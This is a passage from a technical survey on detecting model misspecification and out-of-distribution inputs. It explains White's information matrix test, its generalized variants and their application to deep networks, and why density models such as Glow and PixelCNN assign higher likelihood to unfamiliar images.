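The maximum softmax probability looks better by this standard. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that it and similar probability-based scores were the best at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar images. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which many scores that beat the maximum softmax probability at OOD detection were worse at separating right from wrong predictions. This makes sense because uncertainty about the label is a direct sign of a likely mistake, even though it is a poor sign of novelty. A misspecification measure should therefore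 have to beat the maximum softmax probability if it is meant to catch wrong predictions, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance if it is meant to find new classes.

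## The information matrix test: the classical check for a wrong model

The information matrix test is the classical general test for misspecification. Halbert White introduced it in the 1982 paper that also gave the theory of the pseudo-true parameter. The test compares the average Hessian of the loss with the average outer product of the log-likelihood gradients, two matrices that match when the model is correct. It requires neither a rival model nor the unknown entropy of the data, so it can provide evidence of misspecification that is not available from the loss value alone.

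### Why the two matrices agree in a correct model

The agreement follows from the fact that probabilities integrate to 1. Since $\int f(x;\theta)\,dx=1$ for every $\theta$, the derivative of the integral is zero. The derivative of $f$ is $f\,\nabla_\theta\log f$, or $f g$, so

$$\int g(x;\theta)\,f(x;\theta)\,dx=0.$$

The gradients therefore average to zero over data drawn from the model. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

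$$\int \left(\nabla_\theta^2\log f\right) f\,dx+\int g\,g^{\top} f\,dx=0,$$

which rearranges to the information matrix equality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim f_\theta}\left[g\,g^{\top}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim f_\theta}\left[-\nabla_\theta^2\log f(x;\theta)\right].$$

The left side is the Fisher information, and the right side is the expected Hessian of the negative log-likelihood.

Both averages run over data that the model itself generates, so the equality holds for any sufficiently smooth model, right or wrong. White's test takes the same averages over real data, which come from $p$:

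$$C=\mathbb{E}_p\left[g\,g^{\top}\right],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}_p\left[-\nabla_\theta^2\log f(x;\theta^*)\right],$$

with the gradients also taken at $\theta^*$, the parameter to which the fit converges. If the class is well-specified, then $p=f_{\theta^*}$ and the equality gives $C=H$. A difference between $C$ and $H$ therefore proves that the class is misspecified.

Golden and colleagues state that equal matrices do not imply a correct model, because the test uses only averages of first and second derivatives, and a wrong model can get those right.

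### A Gaussian with the wrong variance

Suppose the model is a Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance fixed at 1. For an observation $x$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is $x-\theta$ and the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood is 1, so $H=1$ for any data. At the fitted mean, $C$ is the variance of the data. If the data have variance 4, then $C=4$, which differs from $H$, so the model is wrong.

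With 100 observations from a correct model, the mean squared gradient has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.14, so a value of 4 is 21 standard errors above the expected value of 1. Smaller faults take far more data to detect. If the true variance were 1.1, a 5% test would need about 1,700 observations for 80% power.

The test can use the trained parameters as they are or refit them to the new data. The table shows both versions for a model trained on data with mean 0.

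| New data | Average gradient, frozen model | $C$, frozen model | $C$, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian, mean 2, variance 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Either +1 or −1, equally likely | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shifting the mean by 2 raises the frozen model's mean squared gradient to 5, which is the variance of 1 plus the squared shift. Refitting moves the model's mean to 2 and removes this evidence, because the class of Gaussians with variance 1 contains the new distribution. White's original test uses refitted parameters, so it can miss a change of distribution entirely, and a detector would have to keep the model frozen. For small shifts, the average gradient is more sensitive than the mean squared gradient. With 100 observations, a shift of 0.3 moves the average gradient by three standard errors and the mean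 squared gradient by less than one. $C$ helps in the case in the second row, where the gradients cancel on average but are too large.

The last row shows a wrong model that passes the test. The data take only the values +1 and −1, so their distribution is far from Gaussian, but their variance is 1, and the matrices therefore agree however much data there is.

A single input gives only one squared gradient. An observation at $x=2$ gives 4, the same as the average in the second row, but when the model is correct, 4.6% of observations give a value at least that large. On a single input, the test measures only how far the input lies from the mean, so it is suited to judging batches.

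### Turning the comparison into a test

With $k$ parameters the matrices have $k(k+1)/2$ distinct entries, and White's full test compares them all. If $\hat d$ is the vector of estimated differences and $\hat V$ estimates the covariance of $\sqrt{n}\,\hat d$, the statistic is

$$W=n\,\hat d^{\top}\hat V^{-1}\hat d.$$

When the model is correct and $n$ is large, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k(k+1)/2$ degrees of freedom, one for each separate difference used to compute $W$. This distribution gives the p-value.

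In practice the full test behaved erratically. *New Directions in Information Matrix Testing* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2013) reviews simulations in which it needed excessively large samples, and points to its degrees of freedom, which grow with the square of the number of parameters. Estimating $\hat V$ also requires third derivatives of the log-likelihood. In the 1980s, Andrew Chesher and Tony Lancaster showed how to replace these with first and second derivatives if the model is correct, but the resulting test often had the wrong false alarm rate.

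The generalized tests in the 2013 paper compare a few summaries of the matrices instead of every entry. One test compares all $k$ eigenvalues and has $k$ degrees of freedom. A second compares the determinants, which weight small and large eigenvalues equally. A third compares the traces of the inverse matrices, which depend mostly on the directions where the data constrain the parameters least. A fourth checks whether $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)/k$ equals 1. The last three each have one degree of freedom, however large the model.

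Comparing summaries of $H$ and $C$ can miss a difference between the matrices. If $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, their eigenvalues, determinants and traces all match. But $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)/2$ is 1.25, whereas it would be 1 if the matrices were equal, so a test based on it would detect the difference with enough data.

Golden and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with seven parameters to 16,189 discharge records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The model predicted a diagnosis of alcohol abuse or dependence from age group, sex, marital status and ethnicity. They then generated 100,000 artificial data sets from the fitted model at each of four sample sizes. They measured the false alarm rate by refitting the same model to these data. To measure power, they fitted a subtly wrong model, which used age as a number instead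 of three age groups and added an indicator for divorce.

At the full sample size, the six tests had false alarm rates between 5.1% and 5.9% at a nominal 5%. The match was worse at strict thresholds, where the actual rate was as high as 0.29% at a nominal 0.1%. This matters for a monitor that runs constantly and must raise few false alarms. The eigenvalue test distinguished the wrong model from the right one with an AUROC of 0.916 with 1,619 records and 0.996 with 4,047.

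The two models fitted the original records almost equally well, with no significant difference in estimated predictive loss ($p=0.196$). Yet all six tests rejected the wrong model and none rejected the other. The tests therefore have an advantage over comparing losses, although the sample sizes are large for models with seven parameters.

A later simulation by Golden and colleagues, using a logistic regression with four parameters and 16,000 observations, shows how much the choice of summary matters. At a nominal 5% level, tests of one-way summaries had false alarm rates of 5.5% to 6.2%, while two tests designed to detect any difference between the matrices had rates of 9.3% and 12.3%. The Lancaster-Chesher shortcut lowered the one-way tests' false alarm rates to below 5%, but most of these tests then needed about 15,000 observations to detect the wrong model well, compared with about 4,000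 with third derivatives.

In *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026) applied the shortcut to a model that infers which skills a pupil has mastered from answers to a test. They used 15 questions about subtracting fractions, five skills and a table of which skills each question requires. With two parameters per question, White's full test would have 465 degrees of freedom. One of the new tests has one degree of freedom and checks whether $\mathrm{Tr}(C^{-1}H)/k$ equals 1. The other has two and also checks whether $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)/k$ equals 1. Both conditions hold only if the matrices are equal, because the eigenvalues of $C^{-1}H$ are positive, and they and their reciprocals can both average 1 only if every eigenvalue is 1.

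They fitted the model to answers from 536 pupils and simulated 500 data sets of 134 pupils each. The false alarm rate stayed close to or below the nominal rate at the usual thresholds. When they deleted the second and fourth skills from the model, both tests detected the fault with an AUROC above 0.99. Deleting the first, third and fourth skills gave AUROCs of 0.82 for the simpler test and 0.77 for the other. Deleting only the fifth skill, which just two questions require, gave about 0.6.

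A determinant test on the same questions gave similarly varied results. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and Golden (2024), in *Assessment of Misspecification in CDMs using a Generalized Information Matrix Test*, flipped random entries in the table of required skills. The AUROC was 0.46 with 1% of entries flipped, 0.54 with 5%, 0.87 with 10% and 0.92 with 20%. At 5%, the confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.85, so whether the test detected an error depended heavily on which entries were wrong.

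A general test has low power against particular faults. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, if the noise level is known, the line's errors raise the mean squared residual by only 2.2%. A test of that excess needs about 32,000 labelled observations to reach 80% power, compared with about 350 for the test aimed at curvature. The fault is obvious outside the training range. At $x=3$, the squared residual is on average about 150 times what the noise alone would give, so one labelled observation is enough to detect the fault.

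### What the test measures in a classifier

For a network with two classes, the trace comparison has a simple meaning. Let $q$ be the predicted probability of class 1, $z$ the corresponding logit and $y$ the true label, 0 or 1. The log-likelihood gradient is $(y-q)\nabla_\theta z$, so its squared length is $(y-q)^2\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2$. If the model were correct, $(y-q)^2$ would average $q(1-q)$. If the true probability of class 1 is $\pi$, the excess is

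$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-q)^2\right]-q(1-q)=(\pi-q)(1-2q).$$

The excess is positive when the network is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99% to its answers on a new batch but is right only 80% of the time. The average of $(y-q)^2$ is then 0.196, about 20 times the predicted 0.0099. The comparison can't detect miscalibration at $q=0.5$, where the excess is zero whatever the true probability is, and overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

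So with labels, this version of the test checks calibration, and it counts inputs more heavily when their logits are sensitive to the model's weights. In the example, counting errors would reveal the same problem, because 20 in 100 predictions would be wrong instead of one.

The comparison requires labels. Sampling them from the network's own probabilities gives the Fisher information, so the test would pass on any input. Treating the network's most probable class as the true label doesn't help either, because the ratio of the two quantities for one input becomes $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is now the probability of the predicted class. This ratio ranks inputs exactly as the maximum softmax probability does.

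### What breaks in a deep network

The full test is infeasible for deep networks because its matrices are too large. For a model with a million weights, the test would have about $5\times10^{11}$ degrees of freedom, and $\hat V$ would have about $2.5\times10^{23}$ entries. Even $H$ is too large. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) estimate that an exact Hessian of ResNet-8, a small image classifier, needs about 200 terabytes of memory.

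The large-sample theory also requires a single best parameter setting and invertible matrices, and neural networks have neither. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged. The original and rescaled weights fit any data equally well, so the Fisher information is zero along the direction of the rescaling and has no inverse. Statisticians call such models singular. The chi-squared distribution is no longer justified for them, and p-values computed from it are unreliable.

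One can discard the smallest eigenvalues or add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting, but the choice of cutoff or constant is arbitrary and can determine the result, because a direction with almost no curvature adds a gradient variance divided by a number near zero. Golden and colleagues found that the behaviour of their adjusted version of White's test depended on how strictly they defined a singular covariance matrix, even though their model had only seven parameters.

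The test can also reject a network that has memorised its training data. If the network gives every training label a probability of 0.999, then $(y-q)^2$ is $10^{-6}$ for each example, while $q(1-q)$ is about $10^{-3}$. These probabilities imply roughly one error per thousand examples, but the network made none, so the test rejects it for fitting too well. Held-out data avoid this, but a network that is overconfident on ordinary held-out data will fail there too. The null hypothesis is then false even for familiar inputs, so an alarm indicates a change only if its threshold is set from the test values that familiar held-out batches normally give.

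### Estimating the matrices without storing them

The practical methods work because many tests need only a trace or a diagonal. The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in a direction $v$:

$$Hv=\left.\frac{d}{dt}\nabla_\theta\ell_n(\theta+tv)\right|_{t=0}.$$

Automatic differentiation computes it with an extra backward pass, and the result has one entry per weight, so the full matrix never has to be stored in memory.

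Hutchinson's method turns these products into an estimate of the trace. It draws vectors $r_1,\dots,r_m$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and averages

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i^{\top}Hr_i.$$

Each diagonal entry is multiplied by $(\pm1)^2=1$ and so counts in full, while the off-diagonal entries get random signs and average to zero. For a two-by-two matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, each draw gives 3 or 1 with equal probability, and the average is the correct trace of 2. The variance of one draw is $2(\|H\|_F^2-\sum_iH_{ii}^2)$, where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries, so only the off-diagonal entries contribute to it.

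The trace of $C$ is easier to estimate than the trace of the Hessian because it is the average squared length of the gradient and needs no second derivatives. *FIT* (Zandonati, Pol and colleagues, 2022) compared the two estimates on four ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet-50, each iteration of the Hessian estimate took 4.2 times as long and had 22 times the variance, so squared gradients reached a fixed accuracy 94 times faster. Across the four networks, the speedup ranged from 28 to 894 times.

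They used the squared gradients as a substitute for the Hessian to find which layers tolerate low-precision arithmetic. This works because the two traces vary similarly from layer to layer. The same substitution can't be used in a misspecification test, because the test measures the difference between the traces. In Inception-V3, one of the four networks, the traces differed by a constant factor, which didn't affect the choice of precision but would count as evidence of misspecification in such a test.

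Naganuma and colleagues instead replace $H$ with the Fisher information, computed on real inputs with labels sampled from the network. The comparison with $C$ remains meaningful because $C$ uses the true labels. For ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the replacement is exact for the diagonal, and therefore for the trace, because the logits are piecewise linear in any single weight. Weights in different layers multiply each other, which gives the Hessian off-diagonal terms that the Fisher information lacks, so the full matrices can differ even though Naganuma and colleagues call the replacement exact.

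*Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) compares two common estimators of the diagonal of the Fisher information. One averages squared first derivatives and the other averages second derivatives, both using labels sampled from the model. The variance of each is inversely proportional to the number of samples, but neither is always more accurate. In the Gaussian example, the second derivative is 1 for every observation, so it has no variance, while the squared first derivative has a variance of 2. In a deep network, second derivatives take much more computation, and they are guaranteed to give the right average only if the activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU.

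### How far apart the matrices are in trained networks

Most measurements of $C$ and $H$ in neural networks come from research on the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on training data. Kei Takeuchi's criterion of 1976 estimates the gap as

$$\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C).$$

The formula comes from how fitted parameters vary between training sets. Their covariance is approximately $H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n$. This variation raises the expected loss on new data by $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)/2n$ and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the gap between the two is $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)/n$. In a correct model with $k$ parameters, the gap reduces to $k/n$, the correction in Akaike's better-known criterion. For the Gaussian fitted to 100 observations with variance 4, the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.01. One of the generalized tests divides Takeuchi's trace by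 $k$ and compares the result with 1, so research on the criterion also indicates how that test might behave.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) computed the matrices exactly for small networks. The researchers shrank images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects to seven by seven grey pixels and trained five architectures, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks. Early in training, the Hessian $H$ pointed in different directions from the other two matrices, but all three soon became closely aligned. $H$ and the Fisher information were also similar in size, while $C$ was larger. The gap between $C$ and the Fisher information could be large even when the training loss was low.

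They also give a bound that helps explain this. The squared distance between $C$ and $H$ is at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence

$$D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,f_\theta)=\int\frac{(p-f_\theta)^2}{f_\theta}.$$

Because $f_\theta$ is in the denominator, a single outcome to which the model gives far too little probability can make the divergence very large while barely changing the average loss. Comparing the matrices may therefore detect rare, confident mistakes that are hard to see in the loss. The same property makes the matrices sensitive to a few mislabelled examples. The result is an upper bound, so a large divergence doesn't guarantee that the matrices will differ much.

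In these networks, Takeuchi's criterion predicted the generalization gap well, much better than the trace of the Hessian alone. Replacing $H$ with the Fisher information made almost no difference. The ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(C)/\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I})$, which takes less computation, worked best when the gap was large, but it overestimated small gaps. But Thomas and colleagues computed the matrices on labelled test data, so their results aren't evidence that the criterion can be used to predict failure before labels are available.

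Naganuma and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, including VGG-16 with about 134 million parameters. For the large networks, they used only the diagonals of the matrices or the ratio of their traces. The estimates correlated with the generalization gap in networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, a network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features, and it behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. Far from this regime, the correlation disappeared. In a small three-layer network without skip connections, the correlation was negative even with the exact matrices, so approximation error can't explain that result.

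They attribute the failure to singularity. Near the kernel regime the fit has a unique solution and the classical theory roughly applies, but a network that learns new features during training violates the theory's assumptions. They judged closeness to the regime mainly by the ratio of parameters to training examples, which they acknowledge is not sufficient. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which most modern image classifiers use. The results therefore give little support for the criterion in ordinary trained networks. The results also concern the generalization gap, which can be large because a network has overfitted a small data set, even if its model class contains the truth.

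### No detector built on the equality

No published work appears to use the information matrix test to detect OOD inputs in deep networks. Several methods use quantities from the test for other purposes. *Cockpit* (2021), a tool for debugging training, computes Takeuchi's criterion as an indicator of the generalization gap. *Fishr* (2021) makes the variance of the gradients similar across several training distributions so that a network will generalize better to new ones.

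The OOD detectors closest to this test use the Fisher information to scale a gradient and never compare it with a second matrix. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) replaces the Fisher information matrix with a diagonal approximation or the identity, because inverting it is impractical and may be impossible. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of the gradient in each layer.

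A direct version of the test would be feasible for labelled batches. With the network frozen, one would compute $\mathrm{Tr}(C)/\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I})$ on each new batch and rank it among the ratios from familiar held-out batches. The rank would give a p-value, as with the heuristic scores, and no matrix would have to be inverted. This could suit a forecasting system that receives the right answers within days, but it would have to outperform a plain calibration check on the same labels. For a density model, the test would need no labels, and the ratio would compare the gradients of new inputs with those of samples from the model.

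## Density models that rate unfamiliar images as more probable

A density model offers a simple way to detect OOD inputs without labels, by flagging any input whose density falls below a threshold. Christopher Bishop proposed this rule in 1994 for deciding when to trust a neural network. The threshold can be set so that, say, 95% of familiar inputs pass. In 2018, researchers found that the rule did far worse than chance on some common pairs of image data sets.

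### The failure of 2018

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of density model and studied flows most closely. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$ that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

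where the last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. The other two were PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder, which gives a lower bound on the log-density.

They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more probable image. A flow called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on photographs of house numbers. When trained on pictures of clothing, it averaged 2.96 on clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of just over one bit per dimension makes the density of a typical house-number photograph about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

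PixelCNN, the autoencoder, and Glow models trained on faces or ImageNet failed in the same way, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently found the same failure. Its Glow model detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.075, which means it nearly always rated them as more probable than familiar images.

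Nalisnick and colleagues trace part of the effect to pixel variance. CIFAR-10 images and house numbers have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. For a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, a second-order expansion of the log-density around the shared mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log p]\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c}\alpha_c^2\left(v_{\text{train},c}-v_{\text{new},c}\right).$$

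Here $v_c$ is the pixel variance in colour channel $c$, $\alpha_c$ depends on the flow's weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. House numbers have the lower variance in all three channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2 and 53.6 against 68.1), so the difference is positive for practically any weights. Lowering the contrast of images also raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts. The expansion is crude, but if it holds, no flow of this restricted kind can assign house numbers a lower likelihood. If the true density is lower for house numbers, this class of flows is misspecified.

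### One wide Gaussian fitted to two narrow ones

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, argue that we should expect such failures from misspecified models. In their example, half the data come from a Gaussian centred at −1 and half from one centred at 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Fitting a single Gaussian to these data by maximum likelihood gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01.

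| | True density | Fitted density |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ or $x=1$ | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| $x=0$ | $8\times10^{-22}$ | 0.40 |

The fitted density peaks at 0, where almost no data lie. If new inputs cluster tightly around 0, Bishop's rule will rank them as more familiar than the training data, with an AUROC close to 0. More data would not help, because this density is already the best member of the class. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving low density to places where data occur, but penalises density elsewhere only indirectly, because the total must be 1.

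With enough data, the information matrix test would reject this model, because the mean squared gradient for the variance parameter is only about a fiftieth of the corresponding Hessian entry. But the rejection would apply to the class as a whole and would not show that the density is wrong at 0.

Song and colleagues think image models are probably misspecified too, because image distributions are so complex, though the loss alone cannot confirm it.

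### Typical sets

Another explanation applies even if the model's density is correct. In high dimensions, samples rarely fall where the density is highest. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times the density at a distance of $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. Yet nearly all samples lie at about that distance from the centre, because there is far more volume there. An input at the centre therefore has the highest possible likelihood but would almost never occur as a sample.

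Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers are in a similar position under a CIFAR-10 model. This would explain why the model never generates one. Their test therefore flags batches whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(\tilde x_m;\theta)-\mathbb{H}\right|,$$

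where $\mathbb{H}$ is the model's entropy, which they estimate by the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they use the bootstrap. They draw 50 batches of size $M$, with replacement, from held-out familiar images, compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each and take the 99th percentile. In use, the test needs only one likelihood evaluation per input.

The table shows the percentage of new batches that the test flagged. The test flagged between 0% and 5% of familiar batches, compared with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%.

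| Model and training data | New data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

An ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of house-number batches at $M=2$. Most of the benefit therefore comes from treating high likelihoods as suspicious rather than from the bootstrap. Both tests fail when the new data have the same average likelihood as the old, as the letters did. For a Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images were even closer to the training average than held-out faces were, so no batch size would have helped.

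Single images are harder to judge. Song and colleagues ranked each image's likelihood among those of the training images and flagged images that ranked very high or very low. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this method's AUROC was 0.86 for house numbers but only 0.50 for ImageNet photographs.

How $\mathbb{H}$ is estimated also affects what the test measures. Nalisnick and colleagues tried estimating it from images that the model generated, which is closer to the definition. With Glow trained on clothing, the test then flagged none of the letter batches at $M=25$, whereas it flagged all of them when $\mathbb{H}$ was estimated from training data. The two estimates would agree if the model were accurate. With the training-data estimate, the test only compares new data with training data under the model's learned density, and no longer checks the model's assumptions.

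### Small errors where there are no data

The typicality explanation requires that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce a house number, though extremely rarely. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find this implausible in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). They would not expect even infinitely many samples to include a house number, although they concede that this can't be tested. If they are right, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a model that gives them a high density has misestimated it.

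A model can make this error by misplacing only a tiny amount of probability. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million familiar items and never produces any of 100 others. A model takes a total probability of 0.0001 evenly from the familiar items and divides it equally among the others. Each unfamiliar item now has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than any familiar one, so the model ranks every unfamiliar item above every familiar one. Yet its average loss on familiar data rises by only 0.0001, and it generates an unfamiliar item only once in 10,000 draws.

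Differences in density can be much larger for images. A region half as wide in each of 3,072 dimensions has $2^{-3072}$ times the volume, so a model that wrongly assigns a small probability to that region can give it an enormous density. Images of house numbers plausibly occupy a small region like this, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary definition of what is familiar. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The sequence of 100 heads is outside the typical set, yet it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

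If the two distributions do overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitted a second Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the first, but it detected photographs of faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. So even under the typicality explanation, detecting unfamiliar images well is not evidence that a model is accurate.

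They also prove a more general limit. For any test based on a statistic $\phi(x)$ that discards some information about the input, there is another distribution on which the test does no better than chance. The proof constructs one under which $\phi(x)$ is distributed as before but $x$ is not. For example, take a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and reflect every point in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants across the horizontal axis. All the points then lie in the other two quadrants, but their distances from the centre, and therefore their log-densities, are unchanged. Against this new distribution, a likelihood threshold and a typicality test on single inputs both have power equal to their false alarm rate. No test can therefore be best against every alternative, so a detector's designer has to decide which kinds of unfamiliar input matter.

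A model can misestimate density without being misspecified in the strict sense. When Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, both to fit familiar images and to assign lower density to chosen unfamiliar ones, its likelihoods on familiar images stayed high. This suggests that the model class contains models that fit about as well without the misestimation, and that ordinary maximum likelihood training does not find them. This is the underspecification described earlier, and a test of whether any weights could fit the data would miss it.

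*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) defends the typicality explanation. It reports that a generalised typicality test worked well with ordinary density models, and argues that the likelihood failures are therefore not "unequivocal evidence" of a badly calibrated model. Zhang and colleagues reply that typicality tests also work if the model is wrong, because wrongly inflated likelihoods are far from the training average. The success of these tests is therefore consistent with both explanations.

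### Why a perfect density may still fail

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would persist with no estimation error at all. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information in an input, so it should not change which inputs are anomalies. But it does change their densities:

$$p_Z(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

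If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If we record $z=x^2$ instead, the density of $z$ is 5 at the point where $x=0.1$ and 0.56 where $x=0.9$, even though neither point has become more or less common.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. One such change makes the distribution uniform, so every point has the same density and every batch passes the typicality test. They also show that one can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Mapping images to a standard Gaussian, as flows do, therefore does not guarantee that density will identify outliers.

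Zhang and colleagues answer that a point with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so the argument does not apply if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Both arguments are valid under their own assumptions, but Le Lan and Dinh's assumption fits deep density models better, since these models spread some probability everywhere.

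Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, because the determinant cancels in the ratio $p(x)/p_{\text{bg}}(x)$. Choosing the background density $p_{\text{bg}}$ then requires a guess about what anomalies look like. Bishop's rule implicitly uses a uniform background. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Images of house numbers are not uniformly distributed, and a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another.

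### Two attempted repairs

Song and colleagues' repair uses batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations to a standard mean and variance. It computes these statistics from the current batch during training, but ordinarily uses stored values from the training data afterward. They found that switching a flow trained on CIFAR-10 from stored to current-batch statistics raised its result on CIFAR-10 only from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, but raised its result on house numbers from 2.44 to 11.10.

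Their test measures this change as the difference between an image's average log-likelihood in batches where 10% of the images come from the new data and its average in batches where 90% do. It then ranks this difference among the differences for training images. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, including results for the ensemble score discussed below.

| Model and new data | Likelihood | Ensemble score | Batch-normalization test |
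|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, house numbers | 0.07 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Flow, ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++, house numbers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| PixelCNN++, ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

These results are excellent, but the test needs other images from the same source to judge even one. It reportedly still works when new images make up only 15% of the second batch, but a lone unfamiliar image in a stream of ordinary ones would hardly change the batch statistics. The test also doesn't show whether the density is right, because the means and variances it responds to inside the network can change in a correct model too.

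The ensemble score comes from Choi and colleagues, who trained five models independently and adapted an information criterion due to Sumio Watanabe:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The mean and variance are taken over the five models, and a low score suggests that the input is OOD. The variance penalises inputs on which the models disagree. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.00 for house numbers and from 0.756 to 0.997 for faces.

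Choi and colleagues were surprised that the score worked, because it should not work if typicality is the problem. When they fitted an ensemble to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, the score was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood. The score doesn't help with a misspecified model class either. In the two-Gaussian example, every model in the ensemble would converge to the same wide Gaussian and assign the highest density to 0.

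Other researchers could not reproduce the result. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models for their 2019 paper and found that house numbers scored at least as high as CIFAR-10 images. Song and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.09 are also far below chance. Small differences between training runs could decide whether the score works, which may explain the discrepancy. The likelihood gap between the two data sets is about 2,300 in natural-log units. If the models agree closely on familiar images, the variance outweighs this gap once the standard deviation across models exceeds about 48, which is only 0.02 bits per dimension.

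### The evidence since then

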